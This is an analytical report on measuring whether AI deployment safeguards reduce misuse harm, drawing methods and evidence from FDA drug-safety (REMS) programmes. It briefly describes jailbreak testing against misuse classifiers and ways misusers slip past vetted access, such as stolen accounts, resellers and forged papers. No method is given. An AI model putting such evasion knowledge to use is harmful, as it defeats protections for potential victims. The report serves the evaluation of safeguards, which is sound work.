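# Measuring whether deployment safeguards on AI models reduce harm: methods and evidence from drug safety

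## Deployment safeguards, drug safety programmes and the meaning of harm reduction

A deployment safeguard is a measure that a company applies when it makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available, to keep people from doing harm with it. The company may check its users' identities, publish rules on permitted use, close the accounts of people who break those rules, or screen requests automatically. These measures cost money and obstruct some legitimate work, and companies rely heavily on them when deciding whether a powerful model can go on sale. Nobody knows precisely how much harm they prevent, and even the total amount of harm is uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

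Medicines regulators have faced a similar problem since the 2000s. Some drugs help patients but carry risks so serious that regulators allow them only under special conditions, such as training for prescribers, regular tests for patients, or dispensing only by certain pharmacies. Researchers in the United States and Europe have tried to find out whether these conditions reduce harm to patients. Their work is a useful but limited precedent for AI.

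### Safeguards on AI models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, sorts protective measures by how they work. Some change the model itself, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data or training it to refuse harmful requests. Deployment safeguards mostly operate between the finished model and the user, and include access controls, which limit who can use a model or a capability, and automated systems that monitor requests and answers. Developers usually combine several of these measures.

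Cybersecurity has some of the most elaborate access controls, because a model that helps engineers find flaws to repair can also help attackers find them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives vetted security workers access to the company's strongest models with fewer blocks. Individuals can reach only the lowest of three tiers and must show a government photo ID. The middle tier, for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, admits only organisations, caps each at 75 users and requires background checks. The highest tier, for tests on systems such as power grids, has a cap of 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

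An age limit is a simpler access control. OpenAI admits individuals to Daybreak, its programme for vetted security work, only if they are at least 18. It warns in its troubleshooting guide that it will reject anyone whose identity check shows a lower age.

In a staged release, the company widens access step by step. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Only selected partners got Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI also staged a release last summer. Newsday (2026) reported that the company was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a time at the Trump administration's request.

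Anthropic could release Fable 5 to the general public because it had added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch harmless requests, and reported that they trigger in under 5% of sessions. In November, Anthropic still kept classifiers on Fable and limited Mythos to vetted applicants (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

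A usage policy is a provider's written rules, plus the detection and sanctions that enforce them. Anthropic enforces its rules with warnings, suspensions and terminations, and banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Risk-minimisation measures for drugs

For most drugs, the information on the label is enough to keep the benefits above the risks. In *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, Slatko (2015) explained on behalf of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the agency can require a safety programme, called a REMS, for a drug whose risks would otherwise exceed its benefits. Without the programme, the FDA might have to refuse the drug or take it off the market.

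Congress gave the FDA this power in 2007. The lightest REMS only provide information, through a medication guide for patients or a plan for informing doctors. Stricter programmes add what the law calls "elements to assure safe use". With these, the FDA can require prescribers and pharmacies to be certified, patients to be tested before they receive the drug, or the manufacturer to keep a registry of everyone who takes it. These elements have become the norm. Slatko counted them in 39 of about 75 programmes in late 2014. By May 2023, 59 of 63 programmes had them, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023).

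The requirements of a drug safety programme depend on the drug's risks. Riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, can cause birth defects, so women who could become pregnant must take a pregnancy test every month, and only certified pharmacies dispense it. Sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy drug, can suppress breathing when patients combine it with alcohol or sedatives. Doctors screen patients for substance abuse, and a single central pharmacy mails the drug to them. Vigabatrin treats severe epilepsy but damages the vision of 30% or more of patients. Its programme included a patient registry and, until June 2016, compulsory eye tests every 90 days.

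European regulators use the broader term "risk minimisation measure". The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) defines it as an intervention intended to prevent or reduce adverse reactions, or to lessen their severity or impact. Routine measures include the product information, the pack size and prescription-only status. Regulators should require additional measures only where a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Some additional measures are educational, such as checklists for doctors and cards for patients to carry. Others are controls much like the American ones: required qualifications for professionals, accreditation of clinics, tracing of the product from factory to patient, documented exchange of test results, and checks of medical certificates before dispensing.

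Set side by side, the two fields match best on vetted access.

| AI safeguard | Closest drug measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetted access | Certified prescribers, pharmacies and clinics | A prescriber acts for a patient; a vetted AI user acts for himself or his employer |
| Staged release | Supply through a few certified centres or one pharmacy | Drug restrictions can last for years; AI companies have widened access within months |
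| Usage policy with account bans | Label and medication guide, for the written rules only | An AI company can monitor use and cut it off; a leaflet informs |
| Input and output filters | A test result required before dispensing | A filter infers danger from text, request by request; a medical test measures a fact about the body |
| Age limits | Conditions for one group of patients, such as pregnancy tests | An age limit excludes people; the drug condition usually lets them in after a check |
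| Compulsory storage of usage data | Patient registry or product tracing | A registry can follow a patient's health; usage logs end when the conversation does |

### Harm reduction as a counterfactual quantity

To say that a safeguard reduces harm is to compare two worlds, only one of which exists. Call H₁ the harm to expect over some period with the safeguard in force. Call H₀ the harm to expect among the same people over the same period without it. H₀ is the counterfactual. Then:

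Absolute reduction = H₀ − H₁

Relative reduction = (H₀ − H₁) / H₀

The absolute and relative reductions in harm both matter. In a hypothetical case, users would commit 40 serious frauds a year with a model's help if anyone could sign up, and 30 if the provider checked identities. The checks would prevent 10 frauds, or 25%. If a less popular product would otherwise be used for only four frauds, the same 25% reduction would prevent one, which may not justify the expense.

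Now suppose that there were 20 frauds in the year before the checks began. Without the checks, a better model and a larger public would have doubled the count to 40, so the checks prevented 10 frauds even though the count rose from 20 to 30. Using the previous year's count as H₀ would lead to the wrong conclusion that the checks failed.

Researchers can never observe H₀, so every evaluation method uses a substitute for it. An interrupted time series projects the earlier level and trend of the harm past the date of the change. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the measure did not reach from the change in a group that it did. A randomised trial selects the comparison group at random.

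Anyone using the definition must also decide whose harm counts. If six of the ten thwarted fraudsters use another company's model to commit their frauds instead, which is known as displacement, the first company can report ten fewer frauds even though the total falls by only four. H₁ should include harm that the safeguard itself causes, for instance by blocking a hospital's security team during an attack.

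Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. For rare disasters, counting deaths is an almost useless way to tell whether a safeguard reduces expected harm. Suppose an attack that would kill 10,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance reduces it to five. But nearly every year would pass with no attack, with or without the safeguard, so the yearly death counts would look the same.

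The measured effect of a safeguard also depends on the baseline. H₀ is defined here as the harm from a model released without its safeguard. But the FDA often could not approve a drug without a REMS, and Anthropic held back general release of Mythos-class models until it judged its filters strong enough. If the model would otherwise not have been released, releasing it with filters may well add harm, along with any benefits. A company can therefore truthfully report a large reduction in harm compared with unrestricted release, even if the risk is higher than before the release.

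Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 31 physicians who prescribed one of four drugs under strict REMS programmes. Most knew the rules well but thought the programmes had little effect on their practice, often because they would have counselled and tested their patients anyway. If they were right, the programmes achieved good compliance but prevented little harm among their patients. The sample leans heavily towards experts: 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, and several suspected that the programmes did more for doctors who rarely see the disease. Similarly, an honest security firm would use an AI model responsibly without a background check. Much of the benefit of vetting comes from deterring or rejecting other users, and a record of approved users doesn't show what those people did next.

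### In place, effective in tests, or preventing harm

People who call a safeguard "effective" may be answering any of three questions.

One question is whether anyone put the safeguard in place. Process indicators, such as letters delivered, prescribers trained or accounts banned, can answer this, but Anthropic's ban figures show that they reveal little about harm. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half, before the rise to 11.4 million. A sixteenfold rise in a year could reflect more misuse, better detection or a surge in automated sign-ups. The basis of the count may also have changed. In 2025 Anthropic described bans only as enforcement of its usage policy, whereas the later descriptions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Bans on accounts whose owners live in unsupported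 countries do not measure how much fraud was prevented.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the filters. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Access returned at the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That percentage is a surrogate outcome, a result measured in place of harm because it is easier to observe. It doesn't measure how many criminals had used the technique or what they did once it stopped working.

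The remaining question is whether the safeguard reduces harm, and good answers to the other two questions do not settle it. The answer depends heavily on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with their other tools. Even a perfect filter prevents no harm when uplift is zero, but an imperfect filter that delays attackers and exposes them to detection may prevent a good deal of harm when uplift is large.

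A safeguard's "effectiveness" can mean how well it performs in tests or how much it reduces harm. The Frontier Model Forum says effectiveness assessments are meant to verify that measures achieve their intended risk reduction, but the methods it lists are mostly attack exercises, bug bounties and other tests. The European Medicines Agency asks whether a measure reached its audience, whether people learned and acted, and whether patients' health benefited. Even in medicine, asking for evidence of these outcomes has not always produced it. A US government inspector's report in 2013 cast doubt on whether REMS programmes worked.

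### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Most drug harm is accidental, and safety programmes help patients and doctors who already want to avoid it. AI safeguards often have to stop people who want the harm or the money it brings, and Anthropic expects such people to work at getting round its filters. A filter's success rate in June is therefore a poor guide to its success rate in August, once attackers have studied it. Some drug programmes also address deliberate misuse. Dispensing sodium oxybate through a single pharmacy makes sense partly because people abuse the drug, and the European guideline lists preventing diversion, the leakage of a medicine into illicit use, among the aims of its control tools. Programmes for drugs that people abuse are a better model for AI misuse than programmes to prevent birth defects.

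Drug safety researchers also have a known population to study, because a prescription ties a drug to a named person, who is usually the one it harms. This let them estimate that natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, causes a dangerous brain infection in about 11 of every 1,000 patients who have three particular risk factors. An equivalent figure for AI is hard to produce, partly because one person can hold many accounts and a whole company can share one. The victim of a fraud has typically never used the model and will not know that the fraudster did. Anthropic generally deletes the usage data of its strongest models after 30 days, possibly long before anyone discovers the fraud.

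AI models and their safeguards also change much faster than drugs. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so researchers can take years to evaluate a safety programme. One study that Sarpatwari and colleagues cite examined a programme for fast-acting fentanyl 60 months after it began. Fable 5, by contrast, appeared in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that its successor was on sale by 1 September, and another followed on 9 November. In between, Anthropic replaced the single access level of its cyber programme with three. OpenAI's Daybreak rules now differ between models, so an approved user meets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol. A five-year study of any of these arrangements would end long after the arrangement had been replaced. Evaluators of AI safeguards will have to finish within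 weeks, or else study a type of safeguard across many models and accept that it will differ somewhat from one model to the next.

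## The steps between a safeguard and a prevented harm

Evaluators who must finish within weeks can seldom wait for a fall in harm to show in the statistics. They can sooner observe the steps that lead to it. For example, a company checks identities, a criminal fails the check, and he gives up instead of finding another tool. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the check doesn't prevent harm in his case. It helps to list every step, with a measurement for each, before the safeguard starts.

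US law generally requires drug manufacturers to assess a REMS after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, but doesn't specify a method. The FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024) offers one based on a logic model, which is a chart of the steps by which a programme's designers expect it to work, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists a revised draft of the companion guidance on REMS assessments as planned for 2026.

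### Seven steps for an invented drug

In *Putting the Pieces Together* (2024), FDA officials Robottom and Sammarco applied the model to a hypothetical medicine called Drug X. It treats a rare neurological condition, but 25% of the patients in its trials developed heart valve disease. Regular echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) can reveal the damage early enough for a doctor to stop the drug.

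The manufacturer first assesses how severe and how likely the harm is, how soon it appears, and whether doctors can detect, prevent or reverse it. Then it looks for the care gap, the difference between the care that would keep the drug's benefits above its risks and the care that patients will probably get. Drug X has a care gap because the neurologists who would prescribe it don't routinely order heart scans. If they did, a compulsory scan would add little. Many of the physicians whom Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed thought their own programmes added little for this reason.

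Next the manufacturer sets a goal. The FDA recommends aiming for the earliest achievable stage of prevention. Preventing the injury is best, then catching it early, then treating it. For some drugs none of these is practical, and the programme can only make sure that patients and doctors understand the risk. The goal for Drug X is to catch valve disease early.

Inputs are the strategies and resources that go into the programme. Some strategies are meant to change what people know, and others to change what they do. Patient registries gather information about the risk. The FDA warns that knowledge does not necessarily change behaviour. Requirements that act on behaviour directly may work better, but they may burden clinics and patients more. For Drug X, the strategies are compulsory monitoring and proof that the monitoring took place.

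Activities are what people must then do. Every six months the neurologist assesses the patient's heart and sends in a form. The manufacturer authorises the pharmacy to dispense the drug only if the form is complete.

The direct results of all this are the outputs: forms received, patients cleared to continue, prescriptions refused and the reasons for refusal. Process indicators measure these outputs and can expose a mistaken assumption early, for instance when a region has no certified prescribers and patients there cannot get the drug. The indicators don't usually explain why the problem occurred, so someone has to investigate.

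Outcomes are changes in knowledge, behaviour or risk, such as a change in the share of patients who have their scans on time. Impact, the last step, is the effect on health, which for Drug X means a change in the rate of valve disease. The FDA acknowledges that impact can be hard to measure. Many of these drugs treat rare diseases, so there may be too few patients to detect a difference. Insurers may also change their rules, or newspapers may report the danger, around the time the programme begins, which makes it hard to separate their effects from the programme's.

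### Choosing the result that counts

A programme with seven steps can produce dozens of measurements. The FDA wants the manufacturer to choose in advance the one or few that will show whether the programme is meeting its goal, and to agree on them with the agency. The FDA calls such a measure a key performance indicator and compares it to the primary endpoint of a clinical trial, the result researchers name beforehand as the main test of a treatment.

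Naming the outcome measure beforehand matters because evaluators who can choose among many results afterwards will usually find a favourable one. Suppose a programme has no effect, and its evaluators check 30 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck. The chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

An indicator also needs a threshold, the value that counts as success. For Drug X, Robottom and Sammarco set it at more than 99% of treated patients having echocardiograms at the recommended intervals. Thresholds are often hard to justify because many REMS programmes start on the day the drug is approved, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The FDA advises manufacturers to work out a baseline from trials, published research or similar drugs. An AI company that releases a model and its access controls on the same day has the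 same problem, and would have to take its baseline from an older or rival model.

Comparing a key performance indicator to a trial's primary endpoint slightly overstates what the indicator shows. In a controlled trial, researchers compare the endpoint between people who got the treatment and people who didn't, whereas an indicator may be compared only with a target. The indicator for Drug X also leaves out the step that protects the patient, which is the neurologist stopping the drug after a bad scan. In a shorter example, about a drug that damages the liver, Robottom and Sammarco do count the patients whose treatment ended after a bad test, which seems to measure the programme's purpose more closely.

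### When the target and the health data disagree

A programme can meet its target without improving anyone's health, so the FDA considers the two results together in a four-way table. The version below summarises what the FDA says about each combination.

| | Reassuring health data | Worrying health data |
|---|---|---|
| **Target met** | Favourable, but check how much the programme contributed and whether patients still need it | The programme runs as designed and does not control the risk; reconsider the design, the health data and possibly the drug |
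| **Target missed** | The programme may be unnecessary or broken, or the target may measure the wrong thing | Re-examine the programme and whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks |

A programme can miss its target even when the health data are reassuring. If neurologists have sent in forms for only 60% of patients on Drug X, yet valve disease is rarer than in the trials, there are three possible explanations. The neurologists may be ordering the scans but not sending in the forms, in which case the forms are a poor measure of scanning. They may be choosing patients with healthy hearts, in which case the programme could end without hurting anyone. Or the scans being done may prevent most of the damage, and more scans would prevent more. The FDA explicitly allows for ending the programme in this situation, but an evaluator would first need to know which explanation is right.

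When a programme meets its target but the health data are still worrying, the problem is harder to deal with, because better compliance cannot fix it. If 99% of patients have their scans and recorded valve disease is still more common than in the trials, the scans may be too far apart, or doctors may be ignoring the results. Patients in ordinary practice may also be frailer than trial volunteers. Or frequent scanning may have raised the recorded rate without any increase in disease, by finding mild damage that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to question the health data as well as the programme.

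If both results are bad, the evaluator knows that patients are at risk but can't tell whether the programme would work, because nobody has properly tried it.

Even the favourable cell does not show what would have happened without the safeguard, since for Drug X "reassuring" means only that the rate of valve disease was no higher than in the trials. An AI company that hears of no misuse may also have failed to detect it, so an absence of reports is reassuring only if the company had a good chance of hearing about the harm.

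### What manufacturers planned to measure

To fill in that table, an evaluator needs data on both health and how the programme runs. Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), two of whom worked at the FDA, examined in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* whether manufacturers' plans would supply both. They sorted the 540 measures in the assessment plans for 18 REMS programmes, all approved between 2014 and 2018 and all with elements to assure safe use. They did this using RE-AIM, a public health framework that covers reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance.

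Implementation, meaning how faithfully clinics, pharmacies and companies carried out the programme, accounted for 371 measures, or about 69%. One typical item was the date on which the programme's website went live. Another 61 measures concerned adoption, such as how many pharmacies had enrolled, and 48 concerned reach, such as the age and sex of the patients. Only 49 dealt with effectiveness for patients, and some of those tested what patients knew. About 30 of the 540 measured health outcomes. Maintenance, which is whether safe habits last, had eight. (Three measures fitted no single category.)

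A count like this can mislead because one careful measure of injuries is more useful than 20 administrative totals, and Toyserkani and colleagues did not assess the quality of the planned studies. The implementation category is also broader than it sounds, since around 50 of its measures tested what doctors and pharmacists knew or whether they followed the safety rules. Still, the typical plan had 18 measures of implementation and two or three of effectiveness, and two plans had none of effectiveness.

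*Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021) extended the work to 23 plans and 674 measures and found the same emphasis. Under a second framework, only 12 of the 23 plans had any measure of final outcomes. The plans also did not test the assumptions behind the programmes' design. The number of measures in a plan did not indicate how useful it was. The plan for one version of sodium oxybate had 71 measures, while a plan for an HIV drug had eight, three of them on effectiveness.

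There are decent reasons for the imbalance. The FDA collects reports of injuries through its general drug surveillance, even when a plan omits them. Huynh and colleagues add that process data can be the more sensitive measure of a programme's quality, because patients sometimes do badly even when everyone has done everything right. But with no health measure in the plan, an evaluator can only work out which row of the FDA's table a programme belongs in. To find the column, the evaluator also needs the surveillance data and an analysis of what they imply about the programme.

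### The same chain for vetted access to an AI model

Suppose a company has a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The company gives the full capability only to people who pass an identity check and can show a legitimate use for it. The logic model for this safeguard might look like this.

| Step | Vetted access | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Ordinary sign-up reveals little about who the customer is | Share of known attacks using the model that came from false or anonymous accounts |
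| Goal | Fewer damaging break-ins with the model's help | Target for the share of would-be attackers stopped, set before release |
| Inputs | An identity-checking service, trained reviewers, rules on who qualifies | Applications per reviewer per day |
| Activities | Staff verify each applicant's identity and employer | Share of approvals with every required check on file |
| Outputs | Approvals and refusals | Numbers approved and refused, reasons, and waiting times |
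| Outcomes | Attackers fail the check or never apply | Share of attempted misuse that meets the check; share of test applicants with false papers who fail it |
| Impact | Fewer break-ins | Break-ins using the model or a substitute, compared with an estimate for the same period without the check |

The company can read the indicators for inputs, activities and outputs from its own records, and drug assessment plans rely mostly on these kinds of indicators. The later indicators take more effort to measure. To learn how many impostors get through, the company could hire people to apply with false papers. This attack test would supply evidence for one link. People who never apply because they expect to fail leave no record. To measure the impact, the company would need information from victims, investigators and its competitors.

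If the company copied the indicator for Drug X, it might promise that 99% of high-risk requests will come from verified accounts. It could reach that figure on the first day by blocking unverified accounts, even if half of the verified users were criminals using other people's passports. The share of impostors who fail the check would be a better key performance indicator, though it also doesn't measure what impostors do next.

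### How the links multiply

With an estimate for each of the later links, the company can work out roughly how much misuse it prevents:

Share of misuse prevented = coverage × stopping rate × share without a substitute

Suppose the checks cover 90% of attempted misuse and stop 60% of the attempts they cover, and half of the people stopped find no substitute. Out of 100 attempts, 10 never meet a check and 36 get past one. The checks stop the other 54, but 27 of those go ahead with another tool. The checks therefore prevent 27% of the misuse (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27).

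Each of these three figures is at least a half, but their product is 27%. Extending the checks to all use would raise it only to 30%. Even a check that covered all use and let no impostors through could not raise it above 50%, because half of the people it stopped would still find a substitute.

The calculation is right only if each percentage describes the people who reach that link, and coverage is easy to get wrong. A company may know that 90% of all high-risk use passes through its checks. But honest customers have no reason to avoid the checks, while misusers will look for a stolen account or a reseller who asks no questions. If only 40% of attempted misuse passes through the checks, they prevent 12%, even though the company's coverage figure is still 90%. A mistake about substitutes can change the result even more. If one in ten of those stopped lacks an alternative, instead of one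 in two, the original 27% falls to about 5%.

Small errors also compound. If every estimate is ten percentage points too high, the true result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. More realistically, the company will have a range for each link. If coverage is 80% to 95%, the stopping rate is 40% to 80%, and 20% to 80% of those stopped lack a substitute, the checks could prevent between 6% and 61% of the misuse. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to release a model, but it shows that the estimate most worth improving is the one about substitutes.

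The share of harm prevented can also differ from the 27% of misuse prevented. Suppose that 90 of the 100 attempts come from amateurs who would each do $10,000 of damage, and ten from professionals who would each do $300,000. If the 27 prevented attempts are all by amateurs, which is plausible because professionals are better at forging papers and finding other tools, the checks prevent $270,000 of the $3.9 million in damage, or about 7%. The simple product can also understate the harm prevented. Someone who has to fall back on a weaker model may do less damage than he would have with the strong one, and the product leaves out that reduction.

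## What assessments of US drug safety programmes have shown

Manufacturers have assessed REMS programmes, and the FDA has reviewed their reports, for most of the time since the programmes began in 2008. The reports usually show whether a company trained doctors and enrolled pharmacies, but rarely whether fewer patients were harmed. Researchers with access to insurance records have, however, learned a good deal about what doctors did.

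### How a REMS assessment works

The company that sells the drug also runs the safety programme, measures it and reports the results. FDA staff review the report and decide whether the programme should change. When a programme restricts prescribing or dispensing, the FDA can ask for more than the three reports the law requires. Opioid manufacturers had to report after six months, after a year and every year after that.

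In a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA (2018) described the contents of each report on the safety programme for fast-acting fentanyl, a very strong opioid painkiller. The manufacturers counted the patients, prescribers and pharmacies enrolled, and the prescriptions that the programme's computer system approved or rejected. They described faults in that system and breaches of the rules, and surveyed doctors, pharmacists and patients about the risks. They also collected reports of addiction, overdose, death and children's exposure to the drug, the only part that dealt directly with harm.

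Most of the evidence about a programme therefore comes from a company with a financial interest in the result, as it does when AI companies assess their own safeguards. The FDA could request specific information about effectiveness but not require it, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013). That report came from the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

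The FDA could fine companies that broke a programme's rules up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, with a higher limit for continued violations. It could also declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship between states. But according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), these penalties are impractical for simple breaches and could deprive patients of a drug they need. By September 2019 the FDA had not found a violation in either of the two opioid programmes the office examined.

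The Inspector General recommended in 2013 that the FDA seek legal power to enforce its assessment plans, and in 2020 that it seek a simpler way to fine companies. The Inspector General's online record lists the 2020 recommendation as implemented on 31 March 2025, and the office closed the 2013 one the same day. In both cases the Inspector General recommended only that the FDA seek new powers, so the closures don't mean that Congress granted any.

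### The 2013 review

The FDA approved 199 REMS programmes between 2008 and 2011, and 99 of them were still in force in 2012. The Inspector General examined the assessments of 49 programmes. Nearly half of the assessments lacked some of the information the FDA had asked for, and ten arrived late. The FDA missed its 60-day review target for all but one of the assessments. By 2020 its stated target was six months.

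The FDA judged that only seven of the 49 programmes had met all their goals. The other 42 had not necessarily failed, because a programme with four goals would be excluded from the seven if it fell short on one, or if the FDA lacked the data to judge one. Meeting every goal also doesn't show that a programme protected patients, since a goal can be as modest as informing doctors of a risk. The more serious finding was that the FDA had not identified a reliable method for judging whether a REMS was effective.

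### Fast-acting fentanyl: what doctors knew and what they did

Fast-acting fentanyl comes in lozenges, tablets, films and sprays, and is absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved it only for sudden attacks of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance to them. A dose can stop the breathing of someone without that tolerance. The safety programme for these products defined tolerance as taking at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer. From March 2012, doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol before they could supply the drug to outpatients, and each patient had to sign an agreement with the doctor.

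In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) studied 4,877 pages of FDA documents they had obtained under freedom of information law. In the manufacturers' surveys, 87% of doctors knew after one year that patients without tolerance must not have the drug, and 92% knew after five years. Both figures were above the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed would be adequate.

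In 2015 the FDA asked the manufacturers to find out what doctors were prescribing. The manufacturers checked patients' prescription records for enough opioids to cover the seven days before a fentanyl prescription. At the end of that year they reported that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had no such record. The FDA and the Inspector General both give 42% for the same assessment, and neither explains the difference. A year later, separate figures for each product ranged from 35% to 55%. So although about nine in ten doctors gave the right answer, roughly a third to a half of patients seemed to be getting the drug against the rules.

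The doctors who answered may have been unusually careful. Over five surveys the manufacturers contacted 25,995 prescribers, paid $125 to each one who took part, and received 1,508 responses, or 6%. The rate is low partly because they closed each survey at around 300 responses. But they never compared the doctors who answered with those who didn't.

Many doctors also knew the rules but prescribed as they saw fit. In the survey after two years, 119 of 302 admitted prescribing the drug for chronic pain in patients without cancer. The FDA asked the manufacturers to find out why. Two years later, 106 of 310 still did so, and the most common reasons they gave were that the drug worked, that it acted fast and that other medicines had failed. More training would probably not have changed these doctors' minds. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, conceded in 2019 that there might be "a disconnect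 between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior".

The prescription records can make a tolerant patient look intolerant. Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance*, point out that insurance claims can miss drugs that a patient buys with cash or through a second insurer. In December 2017 the FDA told the fentanyl manufacturers to check whether their method identified tolerant patients correctly. A moderate error would not account for a gap this wide, but the 51% figure is approximate.

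In the fifth year the manufacturers weakened the evidence by changing a question they asked doctors. They stopped asking whether doctors prescribed the drug for chronic non-cancer pain, and asked instead whether the label allowed this use. That year 18% answered incorrectly, whereas a year earlier 34% had said they prescribed the drug for such pain. The apparent improvement might be entirely due to the new question.

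The other change was to the agreement form, which at first required doctors to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". Manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, and in November 2013 the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood which patients counted as tolerant. The original statement could be checked against the patient's records, but a doctor could sign the new one truthfully and still prescribe to a patient who was not tolerant. The FDA later said that the change's effect on prescribing was unclear.

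Under the programme's rules, prescribing to a patient without tolerance was a violation, and the manufacturers could eventually bar a doctor for it. In five years, the manufacturers reported no such violations and barred nobody for prescribing this way. They looked for violations in call-centre reports, the programme's own database and similar sources, but not in the prescription records that suggested there were thousands of cases.

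### The missing baseline for fentanyl

Even if half of patients lacked tolerance, the programme could still have helped, because the share might have been 70% without it. The manufacturers had not calculated the share for the period before the programme. When the FDA reviewed their fourth-year report, it asked them to compare tolerance before and after the programme began.

Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*, using an interrupted time series built from five years of claims to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, an average of 30% of first fentanyl prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. The share dropped by about six percentage points when the programme started, then fell by roughly half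 a point a month until the data ended in 2014.

This drop is the best evidence that the fentanyl programme changed behaviour as its designers intended. Opioid prescriptions overall did not fall in the same way in March 2012, so a sudden national change in attitudes to opioids is an unlikely explanation. Other policies could explain some of the later decline.

The 30% from Medicare and the 51% from the manufacturers are not comparable. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their earlier opioid prescriptions averaged the required dose over any of five periods, ranging from a week to 90 days. The manufacturers required a sufficient dose on seven consecutive days. The two groups of patients also differed. The definitions alone could account for the gap between the figures, so comparing the 51% with a baseline of 30% would not show that the programme had made prescribing worse.

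Fentanyl prescriptions fell by 27% when the programme began. They fell equally steeply among patients with and without cancer, so the programme may have kept the drug from the cancer patients it was meant for. About a year later prescriptions began to rise, and they returned almost to their old level even though fewer doctors were writing them. The rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. In 2019 a jury convicted executives at its manufacturer of bribing doctors to prescribe it for unapproved uses.

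Jeffery and colleagues studied a longer period and a different population, mostly people with commercial insurance. Between 2007 and 2016, the share of patients with evidence of tolerance when they started fast-acting fentanyl rose by 18 percentage points. The share also rose by 12 points among patients starting high-dose, long-acting oxycodone, which had a much weaker programme. The six-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on the fentanyl figure, about 11 points either way. Some of the improvement for fentanyl would probably have happened without the strict controls.

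The programme had no baseline for one of its goals, preventing dangerous switches between fentanyl products. These products deliver different amounts of the drug, so a doctor who switches a patient from one to another without adjusting the dose can cause a fatal overdose. The manufacturers found that about 17% of patients had switched, but they didn't know how many of the switches were dangerous or whether dangerous switches had been more common before 2012. The FDA's advisers later concluded that switching was too infrequent to need more study, and the FDA dropped the goal in 2019.

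Evidence about harm was even harder to interpret. In its review of the fifth-year report, the FDA found that abuse and other serious outcomes had increased relative to the number of fentanyl prescriptions, while the same rates for comparison drugs had mostly fallen or risen less. But a rate per prescription can rise while harm falls, if prescriptions fall faster. US pharmacies dispensed about 167,000 prescriptions for these products in 2010 and 40,000 in 2017. If cases of abuse had dropped from 100 to 40 over those years, the rate would have risen from 0.6 to 1 per 1,000 prescriptions.

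That can't explain everything, because poison centres also recorded more deaths and severe outcomes relative to the whole population, although the numbers were small. The FDA later told the Inspector General that some of the rates in its fifth-year review were inflated. The Inspector General said this did not undermine the conclusions the FDA had drawn at the time, but gave no corrected figures.

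Details about individual patients were also missing. Of 291 deaths associated with the drugs, the manufacturers had identified an unapproved use in only 4%. For another 53%, they did not know why the patient was taking the drug. The Inspector General combined the two groups and reported that as many as 57% of the deaths may have involved unapproved uses.

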